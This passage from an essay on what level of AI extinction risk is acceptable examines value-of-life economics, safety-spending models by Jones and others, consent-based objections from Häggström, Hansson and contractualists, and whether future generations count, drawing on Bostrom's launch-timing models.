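European agencies tend to rely on surveys. American agencies rely mainly on wages. If people who service nuclear reactors earn more than similar workers in safer jobs, the difference shows how much extra pay they demand for the danger. This assumes that workers know how dangerous their jobs are and could have taken others, which isn't always true. Economists can also look at what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms. The Department of Transportation's main estimate of the value of a statistical life for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

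These numbers affect American regulation. Since the Reagan administration, presidents have required agencies to analyze the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules because agencies gave too little weight to the results.

The value of a statistical life also expresses people's risk tolerance as a price. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would, roughly, accept the same risk in return for something worth $1,000. Supporters can therefore point out that ordinary people's tolerance already helps to set the acceptable risk on the roads, and ask why AI should be different.

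### How much AI safety would people buy?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the method to AI. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than US GDP per person, which is about $85,000 a year. This is less extreme than it looks, because the risk is to a person's whole remaining life, perhaps 40 years. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread the cost over that time by spending 5–10% of their income a year. Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

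The $100,000 would be the value of removing the risk completely, though, and nobody knows how to buy that. Jones therefore looks for the level of spending at which one more dollar of safety does exactly as much good as one more dollar of consumption:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · βV

Here u′(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from another dollar of consumption. The term δ′(x) is the change in extinction risk from another dollar of safety spending, which is negative because spending lowers the risk. The last term, βV, is the discounted value of the life the person would lose.

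To put numbers in, Jones makes these baseline assumptions:

- If nobody spends anything on safety, there is a 1% chance of extinction, which arrives once, in ten years' time.
- Money can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which would bring the risk from 1% down to 0.75%.
- The curvature of utility is 2, and future generations count for nothing.

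The best plan is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
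| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Jones also solved the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, because the risk was very small or money could do little to reduce it. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose for the inputs, so they are not the odds that safety spending is worthwhile. Nobody has measured how much spending a year's GDP on safety would reduce the risk, and the results depend heavily on that number. In slides from August 2025, Jones draws a more modest conclusion, that spending about $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify.

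In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari, an economist at the New York Fed, questions whether safety can be bought separately, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies develop AI. Lashkari puts all American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, so under Jones's baseline the country would spend roughly sixteen times as much on making AI safe as on AI itself. Lashkari also raises ambiguity aversion, the dislike of gambles whose odds are unknown. A planner with this aversion would act on the worst plausible probability of extinction, which would call for more caution than Jones's 1% does.

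Jones assumes here that companies will develop AI, so the result is a safety budget rather than a maximum acceptable risk. But in Jones's growth-risk model, the same kind of reasoning makes large gambles acceptable if AI halves the death rate. People who want policy to follow private trade-offs can't consistently accept the large safety budget and ignore those gambles.

### A policy that voters could live with

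Shulman and Thornley make a similar case for catastrophes in general, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then consider a package of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the package would cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, it would save 181,500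 lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of that benefit would go to people alive today.

Most of these inputs are deliberately pessimistic. With a risk reduction of 0.5 points, the official $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. The weakest input is the risk reduction, which is a judgement and not a measurement. On the pessimistic figures, the package isn't worth its cost if it reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 points. Most of the money would go on preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion would go on AI.

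Shulman and Thornley care about the source of the values as well as the size of the benefit. A government that gave overwhelming weight to people who don't yet exist could demand enormous sacrifices from people alive today, and would lose the support of most of its citizens. A policy based on what citizens would pay seldom requires much more of them than their own interests justify, so a democracy could adopt and keep it.

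A limit based on the public's tolerance would take into account more than selfish interests. American regulators have already counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. The calculation of acceptable AI risk could likewise include what someone would give up to protect strangers or descendants.

### Tiny risks and large ones

The value of a statistical life is estimated from risks of death of around 1 in 10,000. Jones applies it to a risk of 1 in 100, and a limit on extinction risk might be higher still. A worker who accepts an extra $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death would not accept $10 million for certain death, so the same rate cannot hold at every level of risk.

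Jones's assumptions give an idea of where. If a year of life were worth six times a year's consumption whatever the size of the risk, people would accept a 1% chance of immediate death for a permanent 6% rise in consumption, and a 10% chance for a 60% rise. Curvature makes them demand proportionally more for larger risks. The rise in consumption that would just make up for each risk is:

| Risk of immediate death | Constant rate | Curvature of 0.5 | Curvature of 2 |
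|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 78% | 200% |
| 20% | 120% | 206% | no rise is enough |

At a risk of 1 in 10,000 the three columns are identical, so we could never learn from a study of dangerous jobs which one describes people best. They are still close at 1%. At 20%, people in one column accept the gamble if their consumption roughly triples, while people in another refuse it no matter how much their consumption would rise.

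Jones can reply that the spending estimates don't assume a constant rate. A shortcut that does assume one gives 40% of GDP in the baseline case. The full solution gives 15.8%, because people who have given up that much consumption value what remains more highly, and because safety spending has diminishing returns. When the extinction risk is only 0.5%, the shortcut gives 10% and the full solution 8.3%. Shulman and Thornley can reply even more easily, since a cut of 0.055 percentage points is about 1 in 1,800, not far from the risks that economists have studied. The objection is therefore only a small problem for the case for spending more on safety, but it is a much bigger problem for a limit on extinction risk, which depends on what people would accept in exactly the range where the columns diverge.

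Economists can get some evidence on curvature by comparing how much richer and poorer people pay for safety. From published studies, Lashkari derives a curvature of about 0.3 to 0.8, far below the 2 that Jones assumes. At values that low, almost any gamble for unlimited consumption is acceptable in Jones's growth-risk model. So a planner who relied entirely on people's everyday choices would set a limit that hardly anybody would endorse.

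People's everyday behaviour can't show how much large-scale risk they would accept, which is a good reason to ask them directly. But their answers are useful only if they vary sensibly with the size of the risk.

### The asteroid budget

If people cared about extinction as much as these calculations imply, we would expect governments to spend heavily on preventing it. The economist Judith Chevalier tested this by looking at asteroid defence, where the danger is better understood and the remedy more or less works. In 2022 NASA deliberately changed the path of a harmless asteroid.

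In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) puts the annual chance that an asteroid destroys all or a substantial part of the United States at 2.4 in a million. Chevalier guesses that NASA's programme has halved that chance, for at most $3 billion. Over ten years this would save about 4,000 of the country's 340 million people on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's benchmark for the same period is $7.5 million per life, so the government has spent as if American lives were worth a tenth of what its own agencies assume.

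This rough calculation exaggerates the lives saved because it treats an asteroid that could destroy a city as if it would kill everyone in the country. But leaving out those smaller asteroids raises the implied value only to about $1.2 million, and counting the benefits after the first ten years would lower it again.

Most Americans support asteroid defence. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults said it should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. Chevalier offers several explanations for the low spending. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. They may support prevention but misjudge very small probabilities, and so put little pressure on politicians. Or countries may be leaving the job to one another, since deflecting an asteroid benefits everyone.

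The $0.75 million already excludes foreign lives, which weakens the last explanation. On Chevalier's assumptions, a government that valued American lives at the official rate would have spent more even if no other country contributed, unless it expected another country to do the work. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States.

Shulman and Thornley have a better explanation. Many people would benefit from a safer world, but few have an incentive to work for one, because a campaigner bears much of the burden and gets a tiny share of the benefit. Politicians have little to gain either. On this view, the asteroid budget reflects weak incentives, and cost-benefit analysis is the way to correct it.

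That is plausible, but the Pew survey doesn't prove it. Respondents can call asteroid defence a priority without paying for it, so neither the survey nor the budget shows what they would give up. Chevalier expects AI to be even harder, because the public can't easily judge whether policymakers are spending enough when the probability of disaster is a matter of opinion. Congress and the president kept planetary defence spending in the 2026 budgets and reduced spending on AI risk.

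### What the position must still prove

The democratic and welfare arguments lead to different conclusions about the asteroid budget. It is legitimate by democratic standards, even if unwise, because elected politicians set it and voters have not made them change it, but it is much too small by the standards of cost-benefit analysis. Anyone who wants the public's tolerance to limit AI risk has to explain whether a vote or a calculation of people's interests should take priority when the two conflict.

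Those who favour the calculation also have to choose which preferences to use. Jones bases a 29% cut-off for the risk worth taking in return for faster growth and longer lives on the price Americans put on small dangers, whereas half of the Australians in Noetel's survey refused even a 1% risk when the offer included longer lives. Each figure plausibly reflects what people want. To defend a choice between them, supporters would need evidence about which one people stand by after seeing the other, and nobody has collected it.

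Those who favour a vote have to show that a survey result can have the same authority as a vote. They also need the public they consult to include everyone at risk. An AI built in California could kill people in every country, including those who rejected the risk and those too young to vote on it, and no parliament or polling company has a mandate from all of them.

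## The objection that no majority can consent for those who refuse

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi with three members of a family aboard reaching a canal just as the bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to decline, and compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, then OpenAI's next model.

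Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, notes that the driver at least asks. Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives may be at risk. The cases also differ because nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds for AI, and because AI could do far more good and far more harm than the jump. Häggström thinks these differences all mean Altman should be more careful than the driver.

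Larger benefits are normally a reason to take a risk, though, and the jump is a terrible bet. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% chance of death means losing nearly five months of life on average, in exchange for five minutes. The passengers should refuse even if the driver had no duty to ask them, so the case doesn't show how much consent matters.

In a harder version of the case, a clinic across the canal can give each passenger 20 extra years of life, but only if they arrive in the next few minutes. Two passengers want the car to jump the canal and one refuses. The driver can stop and let that passenger out. But if the doors won't open, it is far from obvious that a two-to-one vote justifies the jump, even though it is now a good bet for everyone in the car.

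Critics of aggregated tolerance say that nobody can opt out of the risk from AI, and that each person can consent only for themselves. If the median tolerance is 1%, up to half the population has a lower limit, and those people haven't agreed to a 1% risk just because others have. For them it is an *imposed risk*, one that somebody else creates without their consent.

A person who claims to accept no risk at all can't mean it literally. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe. But a person can sensibly refuse any risk above one in a million, and a 1% limit would allow ten thousand times that.

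### Why informed consent works in medicine

Doctors need a patient's informed consent, meaning that the patient understands a treatment and its risks and freely agrees to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, this doctrine replaced "doctor knows best" during the twentieth century. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments, calls a research subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". A competent patient can refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends, and other patients can't overrule the refusal by voting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, but a surgeon would still need the patient's consent to operate.

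Such a strong right is workable in medicine because one patient's refusal leaves everyone else free to have the operation. AI developers can't exempt anyone from the risk of extinction, so either one person's refusal stops the project for everybody, or that person bears the risk anyway.

A surgeon can also say how often an operation has gone wrong before, whereas nobody has a record of past extinctions to quote. And a patient who agrees to one operation hasn't agreed to the next. Scott Aaronson has put the extinction risk worth taking for continued AI development at 2%. Häggström warns against applying a figure like that separately to each new model, because the risks add up. At 2% per release, humanity's chance of survival falls below half after 35 releases, and someone who accepted a single 2% risk hasn't agreed to that.

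Consent also serves a different purpose in technology than in medicine. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, notes that it was introduced in medicine to protect the patient's autonomy, while people who want to extend it to technology hope it can make imposing a risk legitimate. A developer who asks the public for consent may only be looking for permission, and may not be prepared to accept a refusal as a hospital must.

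### A veto for everyone

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) explains why giving everyone a veto, the obvious way to respect refusals, would be unworkable as a general rule. People would block each other's ordinary activities, producing "a society of stalemates". For example, one resident could stop everybody else from driving in town, since each car slightly raises the resident's chance of dying, and a driver could in turn stop that resident from heating a house with coal, because the smoke is bad for the driver's lungs.

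Two years later Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, argued that informed consent is the wrong idea for decisions about groups. Giving everyone a veto would be unrealistic, but anything less shouldn't be called informed consent because, in a phrase Häggström quotes, it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström agrees that universal vetoes would have stopped technological progress long ago, and that some people bear risks they never accepted when they have no veto.

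Hansson had two further objections. The first, that developers often can't tell exactly who a project will affect, hardly matters here because extinction would affect everyone alive. The second is that informed consent asks people to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they ought to help shape the alternatives. This is a serious problem for surveys of risk tolerance, because a respondent who is asked whether they would accept a 1% risk in return for 20 more years of life can't suggest building AI more slowly, or building only the medical parts.

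A veto might still be reasonable if it applied only to large risks. A resident could then block a 1% chance of extinction but couldn't stop a neighbour from driving. But the threshold is hard to set. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm has to be before imposing it no longer violates somebody's rights, and he saw that the answer can't be derived from rights. In the tradition of strong individual rights that he defended, stealing a single penny violates the owner's rights. The tradition therefore has no minimum for harms that are certain, and it is hard to see how it could have one for harms that are merely possible. McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* cites two other philosophers, Peter Railton and Dennis McKerlie, who doubt that theories of rights can deal with risk at all.

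If the line has to come from outside the theory of rights, supporters of using public tolerance can propose the figure that most people find acceptable. Society already does something like this when it sets speed limits, which expose cautious people to some danger from everyone else. But the proposal lets a majority decide how far a minority's rights extend, which is what the minority objected to. The proposal is easier to accept for dangers as small as a neighbour's driving than for a 1% chance that everyone dies.

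Someone dying of a disease that AI might cure could claim a veto too, and use it against a ban that may lead to their death. Hansson notes that when every option carries risk and everybody claims a right to avoid the risks that others prefer, requiring consent does little to settle the choice. Defenders of the veto can reply that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, so developers need permission to endanger people but nobody needs permission to leave things as they are. Many people accept that distinction in everyday life, but the argument for the veto then depends on it as well as on consent.

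The Finnish philosopher Jukka Varelius tried to avoid the all-or-nothing choice. Varelius thinks individual vetoes are sometimes appropriate in collective decisions, and that otherwise each person's say should depend on how much they have at stake. Someone who lives beside a planned chemical plant would get more say than someone who lives 50 miles away. This works well when a risk falls mainly on a few people. With extinction, everyone's life is at stake, so everyone would get roughly the same say, and a person who refuses would have one vote in eight billion.

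A research project at Stockholm University proposes that a right against risk should be stronger for people who are more averse to risk, because their aversion is evidence of how much they value what the right protects. This gives a reason to put more weight on the view of someone who would accept only a one-in-a-million risk than on the view of someone who would accept 10%. But it could also reward people for exaggerating their fears, and if the most cautious person's right became strong enough to stop the AI project, everyone would again have a veto.

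### Agreeing without saying so

Geoengineering raises a very similar problem. Spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, for example, would affect everyone, and nobody could opt out. Under the Oxford Principles, a proposed set of rules for governing geoengineering, researchers should ideally obtain the prior informed consent of the people their work affects. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, thinks that getting everyone's explicit agreement is practically impossible and considers whether consent could take some other form.

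One possibility is tacit consent, which Wong calls implied consent. This means inferring from what people have done in a similar situation that they agree to a risk. For AI, the argument would be that people who use chatbots every day have accepted the technology and its dangers.

Using today's chatbots doesn't show that a person accepts the risks of a much more powerful system, and many users have never heard that extinction is a possibility. A bigger problem is that people can't withhold this kind of consent, because someone who never uses an AI product is in just as much danger as someone who uses one all day. Green (2023) points out in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* that bystanders hit by a self-driving car never signed a consent form. David Hume made the same point about governments in the eighteenth century when he argued that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep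 doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying on board instead of jumping into the sea.

An economist could also treat the value of a statistical life as tacit consent, inferring from workers' pay that they would accept a similar danger from AI for a similar benefit. Wong objects that this assumes people apply the same values in the job market as elsewhere, and that those values stay the same over time. It would also let experts who believed they knew the public's true attitude to risk announce that the public had agreed, without asking anybody. A survey is better in this respect because people can answer no.

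### What people would agree to

Another possibility is hypothetical consent, which depends on what people would agree to under suitable conditions. A doctor may give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion on the assumption that the patient would agree, but only because the patient can't answer. If the patient were awake and refused, the doctor couldn't override the refusal by pointing out that a reasonable person would agree. The same applies to people who refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe, because they can answer for themselves.

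Political philosophers also apply hypothetical consent to the rules of a whole society, by imagining people who choose those rules before they know what position they will have in it. John Rawls thought these people would choose the society whose worst position is as good as possible. John Harsanyi thought they would assume an equal chance of being anybody and choose the society with the highest expected wellbeing. Harsanyi's choosers could accept any extinction risk below a cut-off like Jones's, while choosers who cared only about avoiding the worst outcome might accept none.

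Hansson concludes that nobody has shown that people who follow different rules about risk would agree. If everyone in the thought experiment follows the same rule, they will agree, but only because of that rule, so their consent adds no further justification. For AI, this amounts to choosing the curvature of utility in Jones's model and then claiming that everyone would have chosen it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk adds that real dangers aren't much like ignorance of one's own social position. This is especially true of extinction. The thought experiment encourages fairness because the choosers don't know whether they will be among the victims. In an extinction everybody is a victim, so hiding people's identities doesn't help them decide how much risk to accept, though it would make them think harder about who gets the benefits.

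### Paying people for the risk

Nozick considered whether people may impose a risk on others if they pay compensation. For example, a factory might pay neighbours who become ill from its smoke. Drivers carry insurance to compensate people they hit, which is partly why most of us put up with other people's driving.

Compensation after the event is useless for extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or be paid. A developer could promise to compensate the victims of extinction without ever having to pay them.

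Developers could instead pay everyone in advance for bearing the risk. At Jones's figure of $100,000 a person for a 1% risk of death, paying every American would cost about $34 trillion, and nearly everyone at risk lives outside the United States. The payments could be shares in AI companies or guaranteed access to new medicines, which would be valuable only if AI turned out well. Paying people would at least make developers bear some of the cost of the danger they create.

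Payment still isn't consent if people can't turn it down. Some of those who refused the Australian survey's offer of 20 extra years of life and a solution to climate change would surely refuse $100,000 as well. Sending them the money anyway would be like the taxi driver jumping the bridge against a passenger's wishes and then refunding the fare.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's own solution keeps the idea that each person matters separately but drops the requirement that each person agree. It starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, and Hansson works through a series of rules for when that right can be overridden.

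The standard rule in risk analysis is that a risk is acceptable if its total benefits outweigh its total costs. This allows a factory to poison its neighbours as long as its customers gain enough. Requiring the benefits to outweigh the costs for each person exposed would protect the neighbours, but it would also ban most traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's car trip.

Hansson therefore looks at whole systems of risk. A pedestrian who sometimes drives exposes others to much the same danger that other drivers pose to them, and benefits from the arrangement. The exchange needn't involve the same risk. One person may live near a factory that makes something only other people buy, while using goods from a factory that pollutes someone else's town. Hansson first suggests that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's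 advantage. But a society could then give all the dangerous work to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society. So Hansson adds that the system must be equitable, giving everyone a fair share of the advantages.

Under Hansson's rule, unlike under a median, a government would have to show why this particular person may be put at risk, and it couldn't do so by pointing to how much other people gain.

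The rule also gives a rough figure for AI. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% risk of immediate death is to their advantage only if success would bring them at least five extra months of life, or something equally valuable. Optimists expect much more than that from AI. But each person would have to receive those five months or the equivalent, including people who can't afford new medicines, and a fair share would probably be much more than this minimum. Nothing guarantees that the benefits will be spread as evenly as the risk of extinction.

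AI fits the idea of an exchange less well in other ways. Drivers endanger one another, but most people impose no comparable risk on Altman. Ordinary exchanges also involve many small risks, so someone who loses from one can gain from another. Hansson observes that some disasters, such as a nuclear war, are too large for other gains to make up for. Human extinction would leave nobody to receive those gains.

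Hansson's rule also leaves open who judges what is to a person's advantage. If the person judges, anyone who thinks a 1% risk is too much can reject the deal, so each person has a veto again. If somebody else judges, the system may be fair and still override a refusal. The rule is a good way to treat people who haven't consented, but following it doesn't mean they have consented.

### Could anyone reasonably object?

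The contractualist philosopher T. M. Scanlon makes this idea more precise. On his view, an act is wrong if any principles that would permit it are ones somebody could reasonably reject. People object on their own behalf, so many small complaints can't add up to outweigh one large one. Giving a million television viewers a slightly better broadcast, for example, wouldn't justify leaving one engineer in agony.

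Contractualists disagree about how this objection applies when nobody knows who will be harmed. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. A safe vaccine would save all of them but leave each with a paralysed leg. A risky vaccine would give each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of full health and a 1-in-1,000 chance of death.

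Frick judges each child's prospects *ex ante*, before anyone knows the outcome. Each child has better prospects with the risky vaccine, so no child has a strong complaint against it. Others judge *ex post*, by what actually happens to people. About 1,000 children would die with the risky vaccine. A dead child has a much stronger complaint than a child with a limp, so on this view we should choose the safe vaccine.

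If we judge a risk beforehand, our verdict depends heavily on what people happen to know. If doctors discovered which 1,000 children the risky vaccine would fail, those children could reject it, although the number of deaths would be the same. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that Frick's approach has other consequences that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends judging by outcomes instead. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that judging beforehand can't explain why the eventual victims of a useful but risky practice are owed compensation.

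This dispute matters less for extinction than for vaccines. Judging by outcomes favours the safe vaccine because, among a million children, the other is almost certain to kill somebody. With a 1% risk of extinction, there is a 99% chance that AI kills nobody. A contractualist who judges by outcomes has to decide how much weight to give eight billion complaints that will probably never arise. If the complaints are weighted at 1%, the answer will be close to Frick's. If they count in full, no risk of death is ever acceptable, and society is back in the stalemate.

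*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a different test, which may be much stricter for AI. It would discount a complaint by the objective chance of harm rather than by how unsure people are. A coin in the air has an objective 50% chance of landing heads, but once it has landed under somebody's hand, that chance is either 0% or 100%, even if nobody has looked. Much of the uncertainty about AI may be like uncertainty about the landed coin. A company's safety method either works on the system it is building or doesn't, and a 1% forecast of disaster may mainly reflect ignorance about which. If the method doesn't work, the objective chance of disaster could be close to 100%, and everybody would have a complaint at nearly full strength. The problem with this test is that people have to decide before they know whether the method works.

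Contractualism does block one kind of argument for a high limit. Suppose AI would make most people much richer and healthier but bring a billion poor people nothing except the risk. Going ahead could be acceptable by the standard of median risk tolerance or average wellbeing. On Frick's version, each of those billion people could reasonably reject the plan, no matter how much everybody else gained.

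The test offers less to someone who would get a fair share and still says no, because it depends on whether a person could *reasonably* reject a principle, not on whether they do. Others can therefore judge a refusal unreasonable, and the disagreement is then about what is reasonable.

### Consent by election

Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't suit projects that affect whole societies, but denies that AI companies may therefore do as they like. In Häggström's view, they would need democratically legitimate collective consent, which requires election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters well informed about it. In August 2025, Häggström wrote that none of this existed.

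Wong reports that the geoengineering researchers David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer have made the same move. They called for informed consent in 2009, but by 2013 had replaced it with political legitimacy. On their later view, a decision is legitimate if it comes from legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Wong thinks people's preferred model of consent depends on their ideal of democracy. Those who want citizens to take part directly will tend to insist on explicit consent, while those content with elected representatives may settle for consent to the institutions.

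Collective consent doesn't answer the original objection. The passenger who refused the jump has still refused after losing a vote, however well informed the other passengers were. Elections replace each person's consent with a fair share in the decision, which is a weaker standard. Häggström more or less concedes this by giving up the medical idea of consent before turning to the collective one.

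Democracies routinely rely on the weaker standard, usually with good reason. People who lose a vote can campaign to reverse it, and courts protect some of their interests against any majority. Extinction would remove that chance to reverse the decision, and staying alive is about the most basic interest a court could protect. A vote on extinction risk is therefore harder to justify to the losers than a vote on taxes. It would be easier to justify if the decision came in stages, so that voters could stop when a new system looked more dangerous than they expected.

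Häggström's standard is still much more demanding than a survey, which involves no campaign and isn't binding. Voters who took the refusers seriously might also choose a limit well below their own median tolerance, or insist on guaranteed benefits for everyone before anyone took the risk. This would be democratic, but the aggregated tolerance would no longer set the limit.

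## The objection that future people are not asked

Even if everyone alive agreed to run a 1% risk of extinction, their agreement would leave out the people who might live later. Pollsters can't ask those people, yet extinction would prevent them from ever existing.

Some of these missing people are easier to include than others. If a government decides in 2040 whether a company may switch on a superintelligent system, children born in the 2030s will exist whatever it decides. A survey taken today leaves them out, but later ones could include them as they grow up. People who would be born after 2040 may never exist, because the system could kill everyone who might have been their parents.

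Engineers who bury nuclear waste can assume that people will live nearby in 2300 and that the waste might poison them. Extinction is unusual because it would leave no future people to harm. People therefore disagree about whether the lives it would prevent should count when setting the acceptable risk from AI, and the answer can change that risk enormously.

### If every possible life counts

On the *total view*, the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing, no matter who enjoys it or when they live. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills nearly everybody, and a war that kills everybody. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. But he thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because a few survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for a very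 long time.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) concluded that on many theories of value, even small reductions in existential risk, or risk to humanity's entire future, have enormous value. He conservatively estimates that the future could hold 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length. A 1% risk of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 100 trillion future lives and 80 million present ones. Someone who accepts that risk after considering only people alive today has counted less than a millionth of the expected loss. On the total view, that person's risk tolerance is far too high.

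Jones's growth-risk model gives a similar result when AI brings only economic growth. For 10% growth and a curvature of 2, the cut-off was 4.9% when each year got 2% less weight than the one before. It falls to about 0.54% if each year gets only 0.1% less weight, and to about 0.06% at 0.01%. Houlden (2024) explains why in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, which summarises and extends Jones's model. The economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, so people in the far future will be rich either way. Giving them more weight therefore adds a lot to the loss from extinction but little to the benefit from AI.

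Houlden adds this ordinary growth to Jones's simpler model, in which society chooses how many years to run a dangerous AI. In one case, this shortens the best running time from 37 years to 15. Houlden also considers a six-month pause that would cut the yearly extinction risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if curvature is low and, for the smaller cut, the discount rate is also low. In the other cases, the delay to the benefits outweighs the extra safety.

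Houlden puts government discount rates at roughly 2–4% a year, while people who give great weight to the long-term future generally choose less than 1%. Even someone who values all generations equally has a reason to use a rate above zero. If other dangers give humanity a 1% chance of extinction each year, next year's wellbeing is worth 1% less because it may never arrive.

Counting future people doesn't always lower the cut-off, though, as Jones found for an AI that also halves the death rate. In one of Houlden's examples, AI brings infinite consumption and raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If people discount later years of their own lives by 1% a year, the cut-off is 25%. Giving more weight to later generations doesn't lower it, because they would live longer too.

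Adding people has an even stronger effect. If AI let the population grow by 1% a year and carried a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the two would cancel out, and a planner who holds the total view would never have a reason to turn the AI off. Such a planner would also keep accepting coin flips between extinction and slightly more than double the present wellbeing. After ten flips, humanity's chance of survival would be about one in a thousand.

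AI might also protect humanity from other dangers. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and AI would halve it. Humanity could then expect to last twice as long, and the formula gives a cut-off of about 50%. So under the total view, the acceptable risk isn't always tiny when the choice is between building AI now and never building it. But when waiting would make AI safer, the total view supports a very long delay. In 2003 Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

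Many people reject the total view because they think we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create additional happy people. Clifton, in a paper summarised by Queen's University, adds that a crowded dystopia might contain more happiness than a utopia, yet losing the dystopia doesn't seem terrible. Some people who care about the far future also criticise the view. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes the rule that avoiding existential catastrophe should come first, on the grounds that many other ways of improving the future may be about as valuable.

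### If only existing people count

On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. This view gives no weight to people whom extinction would prevent from existing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies a version that counts only people alive now.

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette. A person who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, but the alternative to superintelligence is that about 170,000 people continue to die every day. He imagines a patient with severe heart disease who can expect to live only a few more months. An operation might kill the patient immediately, but if it works, it will bring many healthy years. The patient may sensibly accept a risk that a healthy person would refuse.

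The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

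(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be the same 33% as for the Australian survey's offer, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom has since told a critic that the model is meant to show only that launching raises life expectancy at risks below this 97% break-even point, on the given assumptions, and not that a 97% risk is "acceptable". The later models change those assumptions, first by letting society choose when to launch.

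Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Suppose the extinction risk from launching the AI starts at 50% and falls each year by 5% of its current level, while 2.5% of people die each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of surviving the launch, and so of living a very long life, from 50% to 52.5%. That relative gain of 5% more than makes up for the 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. Later years bring smaller gains. On this model, the best time to launch is after almost nine years, when the risk is about 32% and the gain from waiting another year no longer makes up for the chance of dying during it.

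Other refinements change the launch date but not the general pattern. Discounting later years of life by 3% a year favours a later launch, unless life afterwards would be much better, in which case discounting can favour an earlier one. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have a working system to study, so the best plan in the fuller models is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. The pause can be shorter if the system keeps passing safety tests, or longer if it fails them.

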